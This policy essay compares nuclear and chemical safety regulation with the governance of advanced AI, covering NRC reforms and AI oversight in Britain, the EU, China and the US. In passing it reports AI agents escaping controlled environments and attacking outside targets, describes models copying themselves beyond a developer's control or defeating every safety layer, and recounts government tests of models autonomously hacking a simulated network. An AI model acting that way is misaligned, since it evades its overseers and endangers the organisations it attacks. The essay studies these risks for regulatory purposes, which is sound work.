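Safety improves when operators publish what went wrong, but that information can also help an attacker. American chemical plants have to describe their worst possible accident to the government. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to these scenarios, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the EPA took the plants' risk plans off its website. People could still read them in government reading rooms, but few residents were likely to go. At Bhopal, people died partly because they did not know what was in the factory next door or what to do if it leaked. Nobody knows whether the American restrictions have prevented an attack.

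The conflict is sharpest over technical detail and much weaker over officials' conduct. The Dutch inquiry into Khan shows how a government can separate the two. Its 1979 report named Urenco's suppliers and important centrifuge parts, which Brinkhorst compared to a shopping list for anyone seeking a bomb. That was a good reason to remove those passages, but parliament received only an adapted version in 1980, and the ministries did not publish the report until December 2005. For 25 years, this secrecy also protected the officials who had ignored the warnings.

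Secrecy between officials did more damage than publicity in most of these cases. The Dutch partners did not hear about Khan, prosecutors did not hear from Veerman, and Japanese police forces kept their leads on Aum to themselves. Publicity may even have saved lives in Japan. In January 1995, a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's site, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. It could still attack the subway, but probably with less sarin than it would otherwise have had. But the article also warned the cult that investigators were close, and if it had had a larger stock ready to use, it might have attacked at once.

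Secrecy between rival states can make misuse more likely. After the United States stopped making biological weapons in 1969, American intelligence spread false stories suggesting that it was still making them. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think this may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax programme. Inspections of both countries' laboratories might have shown Soviet leaders that the stories were false, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for any.

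## Did strict safety regulation hold back useful adoption?

Strict regulation probably delayed some nuclear plants, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason Western countries built so few after the 1980s. Licensing slowed in the United States and construction slowed in France before either country had an independent regulator. Studies of Japan and Germany suggest that closing reactors caused many deaths, but those closures followed the Fukushima disaster, which a better regulator might have prevented.

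### The critics' case

Suppose a new reactor would replace coal plants whose smoke kills 50 people a year. Another year of review would make the reactor slightly safer and save an expected five lives over its lifetime. The delay would cause 45 more deaths than it prevented, but officials responsible only for nuclear safety would still have a reason to order it, because they would get the blame for a reactor accident but not for the coal smoke.

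Devanney thinks this incentive explains why nuclear power stalled. He argues that a regulator responsible only for safety, with the final say on approvals, brings "guaranteed stagnation". He recalls that when he asked Indonesian regulators to weigh the hazards of nuclear power against those of coal, one answered that coal's problems were not a nuclear regulator's concern. Devanney would prefer a fixed compensation scheme for people harmed by accidents, and would let the market decide how much safety is worth paying for. Failing that, he wants one agency responsible for both power and safety, as the US Atomic Energy Commission was.

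The timing only partly supports him. American licence reviews began to lengthen in the late 1960s and grew much longer after the 1971 court ruling, while the Atomic Energy Commission was still both promoting and regulating nuclear power. French reactors begun before 1980 took 6.2 years to build on average and later ones took 9.0, although France did not make its regulator fully independent until 2006.

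Japan fits his argument better. All its reactors had stopped by May 2012, and the new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September, had to approve each restart. In late 2019, only 8 of its earlier 48 gigawatts were operating, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020). Critics called the authority unpredictable and too strict, and the article attributes the authority's style largely to its chairman's personality. Courts could also keep reactors shut. In 2016, for example, a district court barred the operator from running two reactors at Takahama that the regulator had already approved.

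The shutdown also began with an accident that Japan's previous regulator, an arm of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had failed to prevent. Devanney himself says that giving safety too little weight can lead a country to reject the technology. Japan's idle reactors are therefore evidence of the harm done by lax regulation before 2011 as well as by strict regulation afterwards.

### Why Western reactors took longer to build

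*Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) compares how long reactors worldwide took to go from first concrete to commercial operation. The average was 7.4 years worldwide, 5.5 in East Asia and 4.7 in Japan, though Devanney puts the Japanese figure below four.

Benson suggests that the powers of local governments explain part of the gap. A reactor concentrates its risk on the people who live nearby, while its electricity benefits people across the country. A local government with its own powers gives neighbours who object a way to act together. National governments regulate nuclear safety almost everywhere, so local authorities have to use other powers, such as those over land, environmental permits or electricity prices.

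Construction of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, began in 1968 and was essentially finished by 1973. Commercial operation began only in 1985, after major work to protect the plant against earthquakes. Several state agencies gave opponents a chance to intervene. The delay probably made the plant somewhat safer, since earthquakes were among the opponents' main concerns. Benson's study of American licensing also linked longer reviews to fewer minor incidents.

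Reactors in federal countries took 18 months longer to build than those in centralised ones. After Benson adjusted for design, national income, major accidents and other factors, they still took 22.6 percent longer. He also used a more detailed score of how much power local and regional governments have. A one standard deviation increase in that score was associated with about 9.5 percent more construction time, or eight months for a typical large reactor.

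This evidence is fairly weak. When Benson compared only reactors of the same model, the link between local power and construction time disappeared. Unmeasured differences in design may have caused the delays, or too few models may have been built in both centralised and decentralised countries for the test to detect a real effect. India, a federal country, is a clear exception to the theory because it became much faster at building its own heavy-water reactors. Before any adjustment, the correlation between the local power score and construction time is 0.167, so the score accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation.

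Other causes have at least as much support. An earlier study that Benson summarises found that countries finished reactors sooner when they expected faster economic growth and when oil was expensive. A utility that expects weak demand has little reason to hurry. In Benson's data, reactors with standard designs took about 10 percent less time to build. American utilities mostly ordered customised plants, with four reactor suppliers and about 20 engineering firms competing for the work, while France had one supplier and one utility. Delays also add interest costs, and financing makes up about 17 percent of a reactor's capital cost even under ideal conditions.

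A licence does not guarantee a finished plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors in South Carolina in 2012, but the owners abandoned them in 2017 after their main contractor went bankrupt.

Critics can reasonably reply that regulators cause some of these problems. If a rule changes halfway through construction, the builder may have to pay for the original work, its removal and its replacement. That cost might look like poor project management in the accounts. Nobody has separated the effects of rule changes from those of poor management well enough to say how much of the delay came from safety rules.

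### How many people died because reactors closed?

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) provides the best Japanese estimate. Japan replaced its nuclear power mainly with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Each region had a single electricity company, and the government had to approve its prices. Prices rose 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, but 15 percent in Chugoku, which had got 3 percent.

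These increases came in jumps, at different times in different regions, which let the researchers estimate how households in 21 large cities responded between 2007 and 2014. People cut their electricity use one to two months after a price rise, especially in winter. The researchers also found that very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so scaling up gives an estimate of more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

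The researchers compare this with a projection of 130 deaths from Fukushima's radiation. But their research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020), adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, for a total of about 1,360, slightly more than they estimated in the 21 cities. Their claim that ending nuclear production killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the rest of Japan having responded as the big cities did. It may not have, since homes in the north rely more on kerosene and gas for heating.

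World oil prices also peaked in 2012, so electricity bills would have risen somewhat even if the reactors had kept running. But the estimate covers only deaths linked to cold and higher prices, not any deaths from smoke from burning more fossil fuel.

The German government closed eight nuclear reactors in 2011 and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants and machine learning to estimate the effects of the closures. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and they estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

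An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), had put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), attributed over 70 percent of that to 1,100 extra deaths a year. The researchers calculated these deaths from the extra pollution rather than counting them directly, and the drop between the two versions suggests that the total depends heavily on the assumptions. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, gives a much higher figure of 19,200 premature deaths over the whole phase-out.

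Accident risk is unlikely to reverse the German result. At one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years, eight reactors would have a 1 in 250 chance of a meltdown each year. If a meltdown cost €200 billion, the expected cost would be €0.8 billion a year, well below the lowest estimate of the cost of closing them. On that estimate, the closures would break even only if a meltdown cost about €750 billion.

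Neither study measures deaths caused by strict regulation, because politicians decided on the German phase-out and Japan's shutdown followed the meltdowns. The studies show how much a country can lose by giving up a useful technology, which is a reason both to keep sound reactors running and to prevent the accidents that turn voters against them.

### The American reversal

The United States is now trying something close to what the critics want. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had already asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

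The order set an 18-month deadline for reviewing reactor designs, and the NRC has since shortened other steps. Hearings on objections to a licence often took years, but under a rule announced in October 2026, most should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Hearings will now start while staff are still reviewing the application.

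Another new rule lets a company use an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Department of War as evidence that its reactor design is safe. The company must still show how the design meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any differences from the reactor the department authorised. In November, the NRC announced that its independent committee of outside experts would focus on new technologies and other important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported.

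GAO found that the NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. That is roughly one in six of its workforce. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), its personnel chief said the loss of senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, 510 permanent staff left and only 59 joined, though another 56 were due to start. The White House has proposed cutting 196 more posts in 2027, according to FedScoop.

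These losses matter because the evidence on inspections suggests that inspectors' experience counts for more than the hours they spend at a plant. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had used them only to give 18 employees performance bonuses totaling $335,000.

The NRC's independence has shrunk as well. Since February 2025, the agency has had to submit significant draft rules to a White House office for review, and the president settles disagreements between the two. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that Energy Department officials sit on the committee steering the NRC's reforms. Three serving officials told him that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of that department or the White House. Accounts conflict on how much influence the department has. The NRC's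 former chairman, David Wright, testified that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" designs approved elsewhere, but another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had proposed only that the agencies review designs together.

White House control has also caused delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February. Nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials also told Axios (2025) that the public could lose confidence in the agency if politics seemed to outweigh expertise.

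A supporter of the reforms predicted at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) that the NRC would license reactors faster and with fewer staff. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the new hearing rule preserves public participation, and the agency says the rule does not change its safety standards for applicants.

In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed dose thresholds. *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection* (von Hippel, 2026) warns of long-term consequences for public safety.

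Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment in whether overregulation held nuclear power back. He and other safety advocates instead blame cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. If companies build many reactors in the next decade, it will be hard to tell whether looser rules were the cause, because demand and funding are growing at the same time. Technology companies want more electricity for AI, and Congress recently approved $3 billion for demonstration reactors.

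The effect on safety will take even longer to judge. Suppose the reforms doubled the risk of a meltdown from 1 in 2,000 reactor-years to 1 in 1,000. The 94 American reactors would still have a 39 percent chance of running for ten years without a meltdown, compared with 63 percent if the risk had not changed.

Smaller events could give an earlier warning if the NRC keeps measuring them in the same way. In a September 2026 letter, Democratic lawmakers Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur asked the agency for ten years of data on workers' radiation doses to use as a baseline (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They also asked what results would make it restore a rule it had dropped. But the radiation proposal would change how plants monitor and report those doses, which could make figures from before and after the reform hard to compare.

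## Which of these lessons apply to advanced AI?

Expert staff, independence, inspection, incident reporting and the power to stop an activity would be useful for regulating advanced AI, but mainly while the developer controls its model. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, a regulator can no longer shut the model down as it could a reactor.

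The table sets out what made each capacity work in the older industries and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

| Capacity | What it relied on in the older industries | Whether AI supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical civil service | Reactors and refineries run for decades with few changes of design, so officials had time to learn how they work. | Partly, because officials can learn to test models, but private companies hold most of the expertise and their models change within months. |
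| Independence | The law let the regulator refuse a company or a minister, and its experts could defend the refusal. | Yes in law, since any parliament can set up such an agency, but its officials may depend on the companies for facts. |
| Inspection | Inspectors could visit a known site and compare the equipment with the documents. | Partly, because inspectors can visit data centres, but looking at the computers does not tell them what a model can do. |
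| Incident reporting | Somebody usually noticed a failure, and other plants often had the same parts. | Partly, because developers use similar methods and could learn from one another, but some failures may go unnoticed. |
| Power to stop | The hazard stayed in one place, and the operator could shut it down when ordered to. | Yes while only the developer holds the weights, but not once they are public. |

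### Fast change and private expertise

Officials need years to become experts, but AI developers release new models every few months. Before the 1971 court ruling, reviewing a construction permit for an American reactor took 14 months on average. If an AI developer finished a new model every four months, it would finish three more during a review of that length.

A regulator could reduce this problem by approving the developer's procedures, which change more slowly than its models. For example, it could check how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and which results would stop a release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can now adapt the safety case to AI because researchers have made progress in classifying the risks. But the Nimrod aircraft had a flawed safety case, so officials would still need to know enough to spot a bad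 one.

Most people with the knowledge needed to regulate advanced AI work for its developers. France faced a similar problem with nuclear power and relied on public experts who had trained at the same schools as the utility's engineers. An AI regulator could hire from the companies, but it would probably have to pay far more than civil services usually do. Officials who expect to return to the industry may also be lenient.

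Another option is to divide the work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, describes proposals for private auditors to check a developer's management and security under public supervision, while government staff test for the most dangerous abilities. This would put scarce public experts where a mistake would do the most harm, but the auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that pay them.

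### Failures that nobody sees

In 1986, monitors in Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, but an AI failure may leave no trace that outsiders can detect. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, where outside regulators cannot see them. An AI system with wide permissions could copy itself to computers outside the company before anyone noticed. Kierans and colleagues compare this risk with Japan before the Fukushima accident, where people followed formal procedures while avoiding what other researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge".

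A regulator that examined only released products would miss these dangers. Inspectors would need access to the developer's internal systems during training and research, much as nuclear inspectors check a reactor during construction.

Some AI failures have been visible. Since the start of summer 2026, AI agents have escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. A regulator could collect reports of such events and warn other developers. One study that Hatz reviews recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable, which would make it harder for them to argue afterwards that an embarrassing event did not matter.

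Reports of small failures matter more for AI than for reactors because AI has no long accident record to learn from. Suppose developers had run 100 advanced models for a year each without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, they could be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk per model was below about 3 percent, which would still allow about three catastrophes a year among 100 models. That limit would apply only to similar models, and the next year's models would be more capable.

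Engineering estimates cannot give regulators a reliable accident rate for advanced AI. Engineers understood the physics of reactors well, yet the Rasmussen report put the meltdown rate about ten times too low. Nobody understands the inner workings of advanced AI models that well. A regulator that demanded a numerical accident probability from AI developers would probably get a precise figure with little evidence to support it.

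### Controlling software and controlling chips

Governments find physical things such as uranium much easier to control than knowledge or software. This is a main finding of *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND that compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

Encryption software, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them, is the most discouraging of the four cases. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until around 2000. The restrictions probably slowed its spread, but the foreign users who most wanted it could still get it. Vermeer also cites some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Some products included a deliberately weak version for export, and in 2023 researchers were still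 finding security holes connected with this practice.

Published model weights could be just as hard to recall. If a regulator ordered 10,000 people to delete a dangerous model and 99.9 percent of them obeyed, ten people would still have copies, and any of them could make thousands more. In this respect, AI is more like a dangerous microbe than a reactor. The theft of model weights is also harder to notice than the theft of plutonium, because the original file stays where it was.

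The physical part of AI is the computing hardware, and training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can afford. The supply chain is also narrow, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making most of the most advanced chips using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that knew where these chips were would know which companies could train such a model, and so where to send its inspectors.

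AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are a poor analogue for uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better software lets developers do more with less hardware. These are good reasons to doubt that export controls can keep advanced AI out of a rival country for long. They are weaker objections to domestic inspection, because a regulator does not need to stop every smuggler to inspect the largest developers in its own country.

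Vermeer argues that the right model for AI depends on how the technology develops.

| If AI turns out to be | The closest precedent | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware they can track | Nuclear technology | Control the hardware and perhaps create an international agency |
| Not very dangerous | The Internet | Fund research and leave most rules to private bodies |
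| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Help researchers agree on shared rules |

The cost of a given AI ability can fall sharply within a year. Developers who publish their model weights tend to match the leading models some months later, so a dangerous ability that only a few well-guarded companies have at first can soon be available to anyone. AI Frontiers similarly argues that export controls give a government time, which it must then decide how to use. A regulator with early access to a new model could use those months to find out what the model can do and warn those most at risk, such as hospitals or software companies.

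Genetic engineering may be a less reassuring precedent than Vermeer suggests. He says the voluntary pause of 1974 is widely regarded as a success, but the hazard turned out to be small. He also notes that the pause involved a small group of scientists who mostly agreed on the risks, whereas many signatories of a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it. Even in genetics, shared norms did not stop a Chinese scientist from creating the first gene-edited babies, which he announced in 2018, although other researchers had known about the experiment.

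Regulators also face a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, its design is easy to change but its risks are hard to see. By the time the risks are clear, changing the design is expensive. Soviet engineers, for example, had to alter Chernobyl-type reactors that were already running. AI developers can replace a model much faster than a utility can rebuild a reactor, so late corrections are easier for AI unless the weights are already public.

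### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations?

Much of the disagreement over the nuclear analogy arises because people compare AI with different parts of nuclear history. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history and sorts them into four groups, which cover the early years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

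The works on international agreements are often sceptical. Many discuss an AI version of the IAEA, but most of these stress its limits, including the difficulty of monitoring software and the IAEA's own trouble enforcing its rules. The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body with deep technical expertise to monitor AI from development to use. One work proposes requiring developers to show that their risks stay below preset limits, rather than requiring the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous.

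That optimism may partly reflect Hatz's selection of works. She included only those that draw on nuclear history for ideas about governing AI, so writers who think the comparison useless are probably underrepresented. She also acknowledges that history does not directly show what would have happened under other rules. Still, she argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

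The historian Adam Tooze is more suspicious of such comparisons. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people in uncertain times turn to stories whose endings they already know, such as the nuclear arms race, which governments managed without a nuclear war. The story of nuclear power could mislead in the same way. American reactors became safer, but only after the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

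Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), objects mainly to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A weapon does its damage at once, while a released model does it later, through the many people who use it. But she accepts that both give individuals enormous power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually help others harm millions of people. The head of a nuclear utility cannot start a reactor without a licence, so on this point her argument supports regulating AI more like a nuclear power station.

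AI Frontiers also concentrates on weapons. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the advantage from AI grows gradually as the technology improves. AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, so an agency that treated every use as a potential weapon would hinder much harmless business. A regulator could limit this harm by closely supervising only the few most capable models and leaving medical or banking software to existing agencies.

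The regulatory models that AI Frontiers prefers include the US Food and Drug Administration, which kept thalidomide off the American market. The agency employs its own scientists and can refuse a product before sale, which is close to what the optimists want. The disagreement is therefore mostly about international control of the technology. LaRoche and Panda, in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), consider governing AI at home more urgent than international control.

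### Should AI companies work like nuclear plants?

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and called on AI companies to adopt the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thinks that approach is no longer acceptable because failures become more dangerous as models become more capable.

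Nuclear safety also came partly from trial and error. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) lists it among the foundations of today's reactor safety, along with shared information and the accreditation of operators. Reactor operators could learn this way because, even after Chernobyl, the rest of the world could still study the accident. Robinson's argument is strongest if a first serious AI accident could be much worse than Chernobyl.

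Backup layers would also protect less against AI than against broken equipment. A capable AI agent, or a person trying to misuse it, can look for a way to defeat every layer at once, as a saboteur would disable both backup pumps. AI developers therefore have to guard against both accidents and attackers, while the older industries could largely leave attackers to police and security services.

Liability law can give operators a reason to guard against attackers. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be similarly responsible for misuse of their systems. This would encourage developers to protect their model weights, but liability is a weak incentive when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

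OpenAI said it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reported that in the same week it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. A developer can evidently stop itself, but OpenAI had designed the tests and could have launched the model anyway, whereas a nuclear operator needs the regulator's approval to start a new reactor.

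Others hope that the industry can police itself. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another and presents the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint, though he still considers government regulation essential. The companies share a reputation, as nuclear utilities did. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

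The small number of leading developers also makes it easier to organise a body like INPO, which inspects American nuclear plants for the industry. But the nuclear utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate areas, so they rarely lost customers by telling another company about a mistake. AI companies compete directly, and a detailed safety report could show rivals how a company built its model. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant down.

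An industry body would also have difficulty getting every AI developer to join. New developers may see it as red tape, which is how newcomers to nuclear power tend to see INPO, according to Camacho. Developers who publish their weights or work abroad could stay out altogether. The body could then improve safety at the leading companies without reaching the developer most likely to cause an accident.

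## How much of this capacity do governments have for AI today?

As of December 2026, no government combines expert staff, the legal power to stop a dangerous AI model and enough independence to use that power. Britain has skilled testers, but they cannot compel companies to do anything. The European Union has strong legal powers but probably too few experts to use them well. China can keep a chatbot off the market, but it mostly checks what the chatbot writes. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, relies on voluntary promises at federal level, although three states have passed binding laws.

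| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | Small federal testing centre, up to $10 million for 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year (2025) | More than 125 staff, many not technical (2025) | Spread across a large internet regulator and many research institutes |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | No general right to test first | Compulsory for many public services |
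| Power to demand information | State laws only | None specific to AI | Yes, with large fines | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, for public services |
| Independence | Testing staff report informally to the White House | Part of a ministry | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes AI | Regulator answers to the Communist Party |
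| Incident reports | Compulsory in California, and in New York from January 2027 | None compulsory for AI | Compulsory for the most capable models | Compulsory for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Widest gap | Federal power to compel | Power to compel | Expert staff | Independence and openness |

### British testers without legal powers

A test that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026 is a good example of what expert officials can do. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. It gave the network stronger protections than its earlier simulations had and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every completed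 run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If the runs were independent, this result rules out a true success rate below about 78 percent at the 95 percent confidence level (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

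The success rate against a real company would probably be lower, because the AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But progress since the spring has been very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small company network that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

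The institute could therefore check a developer's claim for itself, which is the main purpose of a technical civil service. OpenAI had rated the hacking risk of both models "Critical", and the institute concluded that its own results supported the rating. The finding also reached organisations that could use it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

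Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra but could not have kept either model off the market. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as "a research organisation" within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies choose whether to let it test their models, and one that disliked its findings could refuse to let it test the next model. Customers were already using GPT-6.2 Astra by the time the institute published its results. The department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so a minister might not welcome bad news about one of them.

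Japan's police did not act on their own chemists' discovery of sarin before the Tokyo subway attack. Britain risks a similar failure because its AI experts have no legal way to act on what they find. This should be easier to fix than a lack of expertise, since Parliament could pass a law within months, while building a team like the institute's would take years. Such a law could block sales in Britain, but it could not easily reach models that American companies train and use in the United States.

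### European powers and Chinese licences

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

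Companies can release a model without the Commission's approval, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks once the model's training passes 10^25 calculations. They must also report serious incidents involving models above this threshold "without undue delay". Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept fixed deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

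The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced AI models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so fewer could test a model. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but companies pay such people far more. This shortage of technical expertise is the EU's widest gap. The history of chemical safety suggests that officials gain little from safety documents they cannot challenge, even if they can impose large fines. The AI Office also promotes the European AI industry, whereas Congress separated the promotion of American nuclear power from its regulation in 1974.

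China comes closest to licensing AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can also have a service suspended. But a 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern the model's output, starting with text that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass most of these checks and still be able to break into a hospital's computers. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, so a model might escape during research before it is assessed.

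The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party, so it can overrule any company but cannot contradict the party's leaders. Network operators have to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly, in some cases within an hour, but the public may never hear of them. China's early concealment of SARS and the slow count of infections in Lanzhou suggest that strict reporting duties achieve less when officials fear the consequences of bad news. China's widest gaps are therefore in independence and openness. Its technical staff are harder to assess because its AI safety research is spread across universities and state institutes, which joined a new national association in 2025.

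Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how AI rules might grow stricter over time. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and later need its approval for them. They would also start by sharing safety test results, and later face a "release gate", at which a regulator decides whether a company may release a risky model. None of the four governments requires approval before training. Only China has a release gate, and it wasn't designed mainly for the dangers Belfield had in mind.

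### Washington relies on promises

The American federal government has moved away from compulsory rules. A 2023 order by President Biden required AI companies to give officials the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

A small centre in the US Commerce Department is responsible for federal AI testing. Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Britain's institute had roughly eight times as much in 2025, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had more than $900 million.

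In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In October the company Scale published a new test of how much models could help with dangerous chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*,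 2026). Such partnerships can help the centre do more with a small budget, but the government then depends on its partners for the knowledge.

Companies decide whether the government sees their models before release. In May 2026, the centre announced agreements to test models before release, which officials described as renegotiated Biden-era deals (CGTN, 2026). In June, a presidential order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give national security agencies 30 days of early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Many details of the process were still confidential in August, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the reviews are thorough (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape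 behind closed doors*, 2026).

The White House added a second set of promises in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted deadlines in December.

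| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A published plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting, if possible, of an independent board committee to review compliance |

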